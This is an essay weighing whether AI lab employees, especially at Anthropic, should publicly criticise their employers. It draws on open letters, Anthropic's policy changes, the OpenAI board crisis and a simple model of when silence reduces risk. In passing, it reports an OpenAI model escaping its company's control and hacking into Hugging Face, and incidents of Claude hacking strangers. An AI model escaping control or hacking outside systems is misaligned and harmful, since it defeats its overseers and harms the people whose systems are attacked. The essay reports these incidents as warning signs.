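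The response to the list was mixed. Stein-Perlman had sent nearly all of it privately to Hatfield-Dodds two weeks before posting it, and Hatfield-Dodds had shared it with some colleagues. Hatfield-Dodds then publicly explained why many of the requests were impractical. For instance, Stein-Perlman wanted outside auditors to test models before release. Hatfield-Dodds replied that no recognized auditors or auditing standards existed yet, and asked how Anthropic should choose among dozens of organizations or stop them from leaking their access. He wrote that telling the company to "do more X" wasn't very useful, since staff had generally already thought about it and settled on the best tradeoff they could find. Two and a half days after posting the list, Stein-Perlman added a note saying he still thought the list was fine, but publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

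His regret shows that a company can listen carefully and still say no, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The company's staff will already have considered most general requests, so an outsider has a better chance with a specific one, such as the bug bounty, where the company had already made a promise. An employee should have an easier time than an outsider, because she knows which tradeoffs her colleagues have considered and which they have avoided discussing.

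Another drawback is that if everyone directs their criticism at the most receptive lab, people who merely count complaints will conclude that it is the worst one. Stein-Perlman seems to have anticipated this, and he guarded against it by opening with the statement that Anthropic was the best. Any critic can do the same, although someone who quotes the criticism can leave that statement out.

### The anchoring argument

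Brangus thinks people overrate Anthropic partly because of anchoring, the tendency to judge a thing by comparing it with whatever one saw first. They base their idea of how responsible an AI company normally is on the other labs, and Anthropic compares well.

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seem to Brangus more irresponsible and less principled than Anthropic, though Brangus is unsure about Google DeepMind. But Brangus objects to using such companies as the standard at all. Brangus imagines several companies building portals to bring technologically superior beings into our world, all run by people who admit it could go very badly. One keeps overthrowing its board, another has an unhinged boss, and another sometimes lobbies for portal regulation. Brangus thinks the right reaction to the last company is to ask how any of this is legal, and that it would be strange to admire the company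 for being so reasonable.

The argument doesn't refute the case for restraint. An engineer choosing between employers has to compare them, and the claim that criticism helps less careful rivals only requires Anthropic to be better than whichever lab would overtake it. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic despite doubting every lab's plans, agrees with Brangus on a surprising number of points.

The argument does rule out concluding that a lab is good enough to be left alone just because it is better than the others. The further the best lab falls short of adequate safety, the more an objection might improve it. If that lab is Anthropic, a large lead over its rivals would also make weakening it more harmful. Someone deciding whether to speak therefore needs to estimate both how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and how far it is from adequate safety, and people who compare labs only with each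 other leave out the second estimate.

### What a lab owes if it builds what it fears

Labs usually explain why they build a technology they fear by saying that others would build it anyway, and with less care. In November 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the race towards superhuman AI, argued that a lab in this position owes extra effort to change those circumstances.

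This is a fairer demand than telling Anthropic to shut down. Even if the company is right that stopping alone would achieve little, it can still explain what it is doing to make stopping together possible. An employee can publicly ask for that explanation without opposing the company's existence or revealing secrets.

Critics were already asking something similar in 2024. Stein-Perlman thought that Dario Amodei was too optimistic about companies governing themselves and that Jack Clark, the co-founder who speaks for Anthropic on policy, was too hostile to regulation. In the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, one commenter recalled that when Senator Cory Booker asked Clark an open-ended question about policy, Clark said his top priority was getting the government to deploy AI successfully and didn't bring up catastrophic risks. Few people who fear a catastrophe get such a chance to tell a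 senator. Clark's answer fails Soares's standard, whatever commercial or diplomatic reasons he had for it.

It is hard to decide how much effort is enough, because a company can always point to a bill it supported or a warning it published, and its critics can still say it should have done more. The demand is more persuasive when someone names a particular opportunity the company missed, as that commenter did.

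### The Right to Warn letter's conditions

The Right to Warn letter, signed by thirteen people, asked AI companies for four commitments. The first was to drop any agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they had earned. The second was to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. The third was to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

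The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go public. They also explained that existing whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

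Someone who cares about a safer lab could accept these terms fairly easily, because they give the company a chance to fix a problem before outsiders hear of it and a reason to build a good internal process. However, much depends on who decides whether that process is adequate, which the signatories did not specify.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed under his own name while working at a frontier lab. He had previously worked at Anthropic, but no one employed at Anthropic when the letter was published signed it.

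Anthropic's absence is hard to interpret. Its staff may have been more satisfied with their employer or more protective of it, or the organizers may not have asked them. The pattern at OpenAI is clearer. Five former employees signed by name and no current ones did, so the letter is better evidence of what former employees will do than of what current ones will.

### Lines announced in advance

Some employees try to settle the matter before it comes up, by deciding what would make them quit or speak. Hatfield-Dodds has done this in writing. He joined Anthropic in 2021, and in a comment on the forum LessWrong he said that he had recorded a set of personal commitments before joining, or later when a new topic arose. Some are hard lines that a particular event would trigger, and others depend on his judgment. He wouldn't publish the full list, but he gave four examples of things that would lead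 him to quit:

- He came to think that Anthropic was bad for the world overall.
- The company abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement.
- It severely or willfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, or misled the public about it.
- He lost trust in the integrity of its leaders.

He also resolved not to count his pay, or donations he had pledged, as a reason against leaving or speaking out.

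A person who decides what they would refuse to accept before joining the company can think more clearly, because they have no shares in it and no friends there to disappoint. Publishing those limits also helps, because other people can then ask whether the company has crossed one.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its RSP with a version that dropped the implied promise to pause. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, although he appreciated its honesty about it. A commenter on LessWrong then asked Hatfield-Dodds why this didn't count as a violation. He answered that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions", and that he considered the new version a better response to the situation. Someone else objected that most people had understood the RSP to rule out certain actions altogether,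 not just until Anthropic publicly changed its mind. The objector argued that if Anthropic knew about this misunderstanding and let it continue, it had misled the public, which was also on the list.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that changing a rule isn't the same as breaking it, but the exchange exposes a weakness in his third line, which depends on a document the company can rewrite. His first and last lines don't depend on that document, and he said that an update he thought bad might well trigger them. But only he can say when they have been crossed, and he will have to judge that as someone who has worked there for years. The line about the Trust is probably the best of the four, since anyone could see whether Anthropic had abolished it. Still, people could disagree about what counts as a good replacement, or about whether keeping a Trust that does nothing would cross the line.

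When pressed for examples of a real violation, Hatfield-Dodds gave four, including going ahead with a risky model without the required approval of the board and the Trust, putting knowingly misleading content in a risk report, and retaliating against someone who reported that the company wasn't complying. These are good lines to draw. Outsiders would struggle to detect most of these violations, so the public would depend on him or a colleague to report them. All four examples were also reasons to quit. He has said that he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he believed the critics' account of Anthropic, but someone else with the same list could leave without explaining why.

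### Dissent on a single policy

Staff can also publicly disagree with their employer about one law without criticizing the rest of its conduct. In September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The legislature had passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. The bill would have protected staff who spoke up about the risks of their companies' models.

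Signing meant different things at different companies. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that it would slow innovation, so an OpenAI employee who signed was openly contradicting the company. Anthropic had asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably beneficial on balance, so an Anthropic employee who signed was more enthusiastic than the company but not at odds with it. Some signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google, had left the companies and risked less by signing.

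This kind of dissent avoids many of the risks that keep others from speaking publicly. The signatories didn't need any confidential information. They gave lobbyists against regulation little to use, because they had endorsed regulation, and gave rival companies' recruiters little to use, because they had accused no particular company of carelessness. But someone who thinks their own lab rushed a test can't say so by supporting a bill, unless the bill concerns that test.

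Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and appointed a group of experts to study the subject, and SB 53 came later. It is hard to tell whether the letter affected any of this.

### Statements about the whole industry

Many more people have been willing to sign statements about all the labs at once. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI's abilities growing faster than people can understand or control. They said that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed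 to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison mentioned it a few days later. One estimate that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, suggests that nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind.

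Signing the petition may have taken less courage than it first appears, even at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei signed it, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies then endorsed it, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive and their company. A higher share of staff signed at Anthropic, probably both because they worry more and because they felt more comfortable signing.

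The wording also made it easier. The signatories blamed competition, which every company suffers from, and named no company that had behaved badly. They could have named OpenAI, because about a week earlier one of its models had escaped the company's control and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In a comment added as a signatory, Walker Smith of Meta called this breakout "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Vie McCoy of OpenAI, in a longer statement that Mowshowitz quotes, said only that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. Two comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with people finding it easier to name a rival's failure than their own employer's.

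A few signatories' criticism applied more directly to their own employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets brief attention across the industry before everyone goes back to racing. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, described building things smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". That is harsher than most outside criticism of Anthropic, and she signed it with her own name and job title. But she directed it at the AI industry as a whole, so an Anthropic manager could agree with all of it without changing anything at the company.

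Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, even though the statement was mild and some of them worked at companies that had endorsed it. They may have feared their managers, future employers, or strangers on the internet. If people want anonymity even when their chief executive has signed, few of them are likely to publicly sign something he would dislike.

Soares welcomed the statement as progress but thought it was still "a far cry from real candor". He critiqued it clause by clause, objecting, for example, to the opening claim that AI could bring a dramatically better future but wasn't guaranteed to. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began by promising better commutes. He wanted the signatories to say that society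 may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought many people wouldn't have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it, and that the organizers were right to leave it out.

Both have a point, and which point matters more depends on what the statement is for. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, and that this one was aimed at a government unlikely to listen. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act. They do that better with as many famous signatories as possible, including the bosses. A boss's signature also counts as some of the extra effort that Soares says a lab owes. Clark, who had told Booker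 that his priority was deployment, was among those who signed.

The list is much less informative about whether staff would criticize their own lab because it includes their bosses. Amodei is on it, and so is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September.

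## How much safer a lab must be for silence to reduce risk

Whether keeping quiet to protect a safer lab reduces risk depends on how much safer the lab is than its rivals and how much a published objection would harm it. Either amount could be large or small, and someone who keeps quiet for this reason has probably never written down an estimate of them. A simple model relates the two and gives the difference in safety above which silence makes a catastrophe less likely.

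### A simple model

Suppose one lab will be in the lead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on which lab it is. An engineer at the safer lab has a sound objection, which she can publish or keep to herself. The model uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the safer lab leads if she keeps quiet.
- *a* is the probability of a catastrophe if the safer lab leads.
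- *b* is the probability of a catastrophe if a rival leads. Anyone who thinks the lab is safer thinks *b* is larger than *a*.
- *d* is the amount by which publishing lowers *p*, for example by putting off recruits or customers.
- *c* is the probability that publishing gets the lab to correct the problem.
- *k* is the amount by which the correction lowers *a*.

If she keeps quiet, the total probability of a catastrophe is:

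*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If she publishes, the safer lab leads with probability *p* − *d*, and its risk falls by *ck* on average, which is the chance of a correction multiplied by its size. The total is then:

(*p* − *d*)(*a* − *ck*) + (1 − *p* + *d*)*b*

Subtracting the first total from the second leaves *d*(*b* − *a*) − (*p* − *d*)*ck*. The cost of speaking is *d*(*b* − *a*), the chance of leading that she hands to a rival multiplied by the extra danger if the rival leads. The benefit is (*p* − *d*)*ck*, because a correction helps only if the safer lab still ends up in the lead. So silence reduces risk only if:

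*d*(*b* − *a*) > (*p* − *d*)*ck*

In this example with invented numbers, the safer lab has a 40% chance of leading (*p* = 0.40). A catastrophe is 10% likely if it leads (*a* = 0.10) and 15% likely if a rival does (*b* = 0.15). Publishing lowers the lab's chance of leading by one percentage point (*d* = 0.01). It also has a 5% chance (*c* = 0.05) of producing a correction, which would cut the lab's risk from 10% to 8% (*k* = 0.02).

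Publishing raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and lowers it by 0.39 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00039. Silence is therefore very slightly safer, with a 13% chance of a catastrophe if she keeps quiet and 13.011% if she publishes.

If the gap between the labs is half as large, so that *b* − *a* is 0.025, the risk added by speaking falls to 0.00025. The risk removed by speaking stays the same and is now larger, so speaking reduces risk overall. With these numbers, the break-even gap is 0.039, so silence reduces risk only if a rival's lead would be over 3.9 percentage points more dangerous than the safer lab's.

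Small changes to the other numbers also reverse the answer. Speaking up is the better choice if the chance of a correction is 7% instead of 5%, or if publishing sets the lab back by 0.75 percentage points instead of 1. No engineer could estimate these things so precisely, so she can't use the model to decide what to do. But it does show that "my lab is safer" isn't enough to justify silence, even if true.

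In this model, a correction is worth more at a lab that is likely to lead. If *p* were 0.60, the benefit of speaking would rise to 0.00059 and she should publish. Only the gap between *a* and *b* matters, so the answer would be the same if the risks were 50% and 55%. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and still agree about whether she should speak.

### What the model leaves out

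Criticism sometimes improves the rules for every lab. If the engineer's objection led to a law requiring better tests, the correction would reduce the risk whichever lab was ahead. The benefit would then be the full *ck*, or 0.001 in the example, which is twice the harm from speaking.

The model also assumes that the lab's success doesn't change how dangerous the race is. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If criticism slowed the lab and its rivals then felt less pressure, everyone would have more time for safety work. In the example, that extra time would only have to reduce the risk at every lab by a twentieth of a percentage point to offset the risk added by speaking. Karnofsky thinks rivals would hardly slow down, which is a reason to expect little extra time, though the example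 doesn't require much.

The third omission is that the safety gap may exist partly because of critics. Suppose everyone at the lab kept quiet and, without the scrutiny, its own risk rose from 10% to 11%. The total risk would rise by 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004, which is eight times the risk added by one published objection. One person's silence wouldn't have this effect, but a habit of silence could. A habit of constant public complaint could also set the lab back by much more than one percentage point, so someone choosing a general rule for staff has to compare the two habits.

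Some omitted factors favor silence. If a lab is best able to drive a race to the top when it is ahead, then losing ground also reduces its power to make rivals more careful, so *b* rises. Criticism can also lead to a bad correction, such as the kind of rigid promise that Karnofsky thinks interfered with honest testing at Anthropic.

### What independent reviewers found

Nobody has measured *b* − *a*. The most useful substitute is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, using an absolute standard and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the results on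 a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, as in American schools.

Anthropic came first, with a C+.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
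| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, current harms and openness. These areas also affect the risk of catastrophe, since a company that protects whistleblowers is more likely to hear about a dangerous mistake. But the area closest to *a* and *b* in the model is existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on its own models and its safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same letter grade in that area, and reviewers called the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

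The size of the gap also depends on which rival would benefit. Anthropic scored 0.38 points more than OpenAI but 2.01 points more than xAI, which got an F. An engineer who fears that xAI will take the lead has a much better reason to keep quiet than one who fears that OpenAI will. A researcher who turns down Anthropic over a critical essay seems more likely to end up at OpenAI or Google than at xAI, so the smaller gap probably applies in most cases.

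These grades have serious limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that they rest largely on public material, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and that several panelists are well known for worrying about advanced AI. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes developers who let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. The grades also can't be converted into probabilities, so a difference of 0.38 points could mean a difference in risk of 0.1 percentage points or of 10.

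Still, the panel had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. One member, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, whose chief strategy officer is among Anthropic's most persistent critics. The index therefore supports the belief that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but offers little evidence that the difference is large.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Anthropic's pledge had been one of the main reasons to think the company was different.

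In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still called its framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 no longer has that language. GovAI's comparison of the two versions shows that Anthropic dropped four things:

- It no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptable.
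- It no longer sets out the safeguards it would need two levels of capability ahead, only those for the next level.
- It no longer commits by itself to security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models. This is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
- It no longer promises a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

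Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters meant to block help with biological weapons. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is more effective and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost.

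Anthropic's main reason was fear of falling behind less careful developers if it paused alone. It admitted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation had not arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky gave a more practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the higher danger levels within two years, and he saw no plausible way to secure the models against states by then without a pause that could last years, or restrictions tight enough to amount to a pause.

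How much this raised *a* depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. Since 2024 the policy had let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. The two GovAI researchers who studied the change already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, which would raise *b* as well.

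Some readers took the new policy to mean that Anthropic would never pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its revision log that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The same month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Unlike the freedom to pause, which every company has, the Trust's new power is a real check on Anthropic.

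Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise resembles the argument for silence, because both assume that losing the lead to a rival would be very dangerous. But the promise was also evidence for that assumption, so an employee who cited it as proof that Anthropic was safer should now think the safety gap between Anthropic and its rivals is somewhat smaller, even if she agrees with dropping it.

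### Nathan Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, wrote on October 19, 2026 that Anthropic still wasn't engaging with the central criticism of its leaked draft bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei answered him on X two days later. Between them, they produced two lists of nine items, one of reasons to doubt Anthropic and one of reasons to trust it.

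Four of Calvin's complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude take the lead in 26% of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on computing to speed up its research. Two more were about the February change to its rules and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that put no binding limits on how the company used its models internally.

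The last three complaints were about how Anthropic dealt with the government. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. After the White House agreed an accord on superintelligence with the industry, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The ninth complaint was about the draft bill.

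Amodei replied with nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said were costly to the business and good for safety:

- It helped to pass California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular.
- It put biological safeguards on its models that are strict enough for competitors to use them as a selling point against it.
- It held back its Mythos models.
- It published a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
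- It clashed with the Department of War over how the military could use Claude.
- It supported export controls.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It published long reports on its models.
- It gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He dismissed Calvin's first four complaints as ordinary business and defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted responsibility for the last three complaints, which he said the company could have handled better.

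Amodei thought his list far outweighed Calvin's. But both lists are mostly about Anthropic, so neither directly measures the gap, which also depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI and Google also buy enormous amounts of computing power and use AI to speed up their research, so Calvin's first four complaints are better evidence that the race is dangerous than that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals. SB 53 binds Anthropic's competitors too, so it reduces *b* as well as *a*. The best evidence of a gap on Amodei's list is the sacrifices that Anthropic made and its rivals didn't.

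Mythos is the clearest example. Amodei said Anthropic had the models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by taking the measures on the list, but thinks other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced it to take several of them. A sacrifice that a company had to make is weaker evidence of what it would do if it had a choice.

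When Anthropic held Mythos back, it accepted a lower *p* to reduce risk, and a public critic makes the same kind of trade. An employee who approves of the delay therefore can't consistently reject public criticism merely because it might reduce the company's lead. She could argue that criticism gains less safety for the same loss, because the company can plan a delay but a critic can't control what happens to her words. But that is a claim about *c*, *d* and *k*, and she would have to defend it for the specific objection she has in mind.

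### Outside evaluators and a delayed training run

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and they had started by the end of November. This should make it harder for the company to overlook a dangerous result, and it gives outsiders a source of information besides staff who are willing to speak.

It also shows how quickly a gap can close. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). If OpenAI keeps that promise, the race to the top will have worked as Anthropic hoped, and *b* will be lower. But *b* − *a* will also be smaller, which will weaken the case for protecting Anthropic from criticism. The better a safer lab is at getting its rivals to copy it, the less it matters which lab leads, unless the safer lab keeps finding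 new ways to be more careful.

At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable.

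These steps are better evidence of a gap than a written policy, because Anthropic lost time by taking them. For now, outsiders mostly have Amodei's word for the delay, which he announced less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. In the same essay, he admitted that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" in balancing its influence over the industry against the risk of speeding it up.

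People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much difference six weeks makes. Amodei believes that with the right choices, developers and governments can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, thinks this would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that the United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. If he is right, no lab has time to make itself very safe just by being more careful than its competitors. The difference in danger between labs might then be small compared with the danger they share, and an employee's best contribution might be to help bring about an agreement.

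### Mikhail Samin's charges

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, published a long argument that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly broken or quietly dropped their commitments. He wanted Anthropic's staff to stop assuming the company would behave well under pressure.

Samin's most serious charge concerned the AI race. He collected accounts from people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, who left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing that frontier. Some employees have answered that staying behind the frontier was a rough strategy at the time and never a commitment. Samin's evidence is mostly other people's memories of private conversations, and he withdrew one supposed quotation from an employee after readers pointed out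 that it was only a recollection. But several people separately remembered being told much the same thing.

Samin also found earlier changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. He wrote that it later removed both promises without announcing the change. In May 2025, a week before releasing a model that needed stronger security, it also narrowed the range of dishonest employees that this security had to withstand. Anthropic listed the May change in its log as a minor revision. The wording is easy to check, so the dispute is mainly about whether the changes were important and whether the company should have drawn attention to them.

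Another charge was that Anthropic lobbied hard to weaken SB 1047, tried to kill it, and did better than other companies only because its staff objected. Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic engineer who had published his own conditions for quitting, rated these three claims "complicated, false, and false". He said the company had wanted to replace a strong bill that couldn't become law with a weaker one that could. He also said he had private information against the claims and that some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before. One reader complained that nobody else could evaluate such replies.

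Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a more useful objection. He thought that calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" meant little unless Samin compared the company with other AI labs, companies in general, or some other clear standard. A list of one company's failures can show that its *a* is higher than its admirers think, but not how far *b* exceeds *a*.

Samin thought the other frontier companies were even worse than Anthropic, but that Anthropic was much more like an ordinary frontier company trying to win than one that exists to make AI go well. Hatfield-Dodds replied that most people he talks to, including at MIRI, think the situation would be worse without Anthropic. Both can be right, because a lab can be better than its rivals but not by enough to justify silence.

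Samin's best argument was that Anthropic's positions kept moving towards OpenAI's, when leaders who were simply learning from experience should sometimes have become more cautious. The removal of the pause commitment three months later fits that pattern, but the outside evaluators and the delayed training run, which also came after he wrote, don't.

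## Whether public criticism damages a lab or corrects it

The argument that public criticism weakens a safer lab and helps its rivals includes two claims that past cases can test. One is that criticism causes the lab to lose staff, customers, money or political goodwill. The other is that it doesn't improve the lab's behavior enough to make up for the loss.

Since 2023, critics have embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic often enough to show roughly what public criticism does to a lab, though no real case has numbers as exact as those in the engineer's example. In most of the well-documented cases, the company fixed something narrow, and nobody has shown that it lost much. Criticism did obvious damage in only one case, and the company corrected nothing in response.

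### Helen Toner's paper and the OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 Helen Toner sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI and worked at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. That October CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Its main idea is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will lose money, reputation or political support if they don't follow through. For instance, a company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, or accept installment costs, which it bears later rather than at the start.

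One of the three case studies is about companies that release language models. Toner and her co-authors credited Anthropic with holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, which they counted as an installment cost. They thought this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They thought OpenAI's detailed published account of GPT-4's risks had done less to convince people of the company's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it.

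The criticism was mild and appeared in an obscure place, and the paper's executive summary doesn't mention either company. But Altman reportedly told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. Nobody has shown that the commission used the paper. Far more people probably heard of the paper through news reports about Altman's objection than through CSET.

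The board fired Altman on November 17. Toner said the directors had long tried to settle their concerns with him privately. Fortune (2024) quotes her saying that he could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation. After years of this, she said, the four directors who fired him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. She said matters came to a head after the paper appeared.

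The paper may have affected the timing of the crisis more than whether it happened. The directors had also disagreed for months about who should fill the board's empty seats. If Toner had left, Altman would have had a better chance of getting the board he wanted. Without the paper, he might have found another reason to push her out, or the other directors might have fired him anyway.

The firing put OpenAI in danger. Microsoft hired Altman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. When executives warned the directors that the company might not survive, Toner reportedly answered that destroying it could be consistent with its mission.

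Her answer is perhaps the clearest statement of mission loyalty anyone in this field has made, and OpenAI's charter, which put humanity's interests ahead of the company's, supports it. But destroying OpenAI probably would not have made anyone safer. Most of the staff would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, without a non-profit board to answer to. Karnofsky would predict this, since he thinks the industry hardly slows down when one lab loses people.

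Altman returned within days. According to another Fortune (2024) article, the board had said little except that he was "not consistently candid" with it, and many people had seen the directors as clumsy amateurs. Of the four who fired him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Fortune (2023) quotes Toner's parting statement that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work.

OpenAI's business recovered quickly, but the people who had wanted to oversee it did not. Tech Brew reports that Altman's allies have since filled the board and that an independent investigation into the allegations behind his firing never produced a written report. The case shows how badly things can go when a leader reacts to criticism by trying to remove the critic. But it is weak evidence that criticism damages a lab's competitive position, because the damage came from the firing, and the directors' main reasons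 for firing Altman had little to do with the paper.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what the company had paid them. Those who signed also had to keep the agreement secret.

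The secrecy made the problem almost impossible to fix from inside. Staff generally learned of the agreement only when they left, and those who signed could no longer warn their former colleagues. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written shortly afterwards, the company had stopped hundreds of former employees from criticizing it and had hidden this from most other people, including many current staff.

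After Piper's report, OpenAI emailed former employees to release them from the agreements, except where the promise was mutual. That exception may have left some of Anthropic's founders still bound. The post noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. It suggested borrowing an idea from companies that publish a statement saying they have received no secret government demands for customer data, and delete it if one arrives. Former employees could similarly announce that they were free to speak, and readers could draw conclusions about those who never did.

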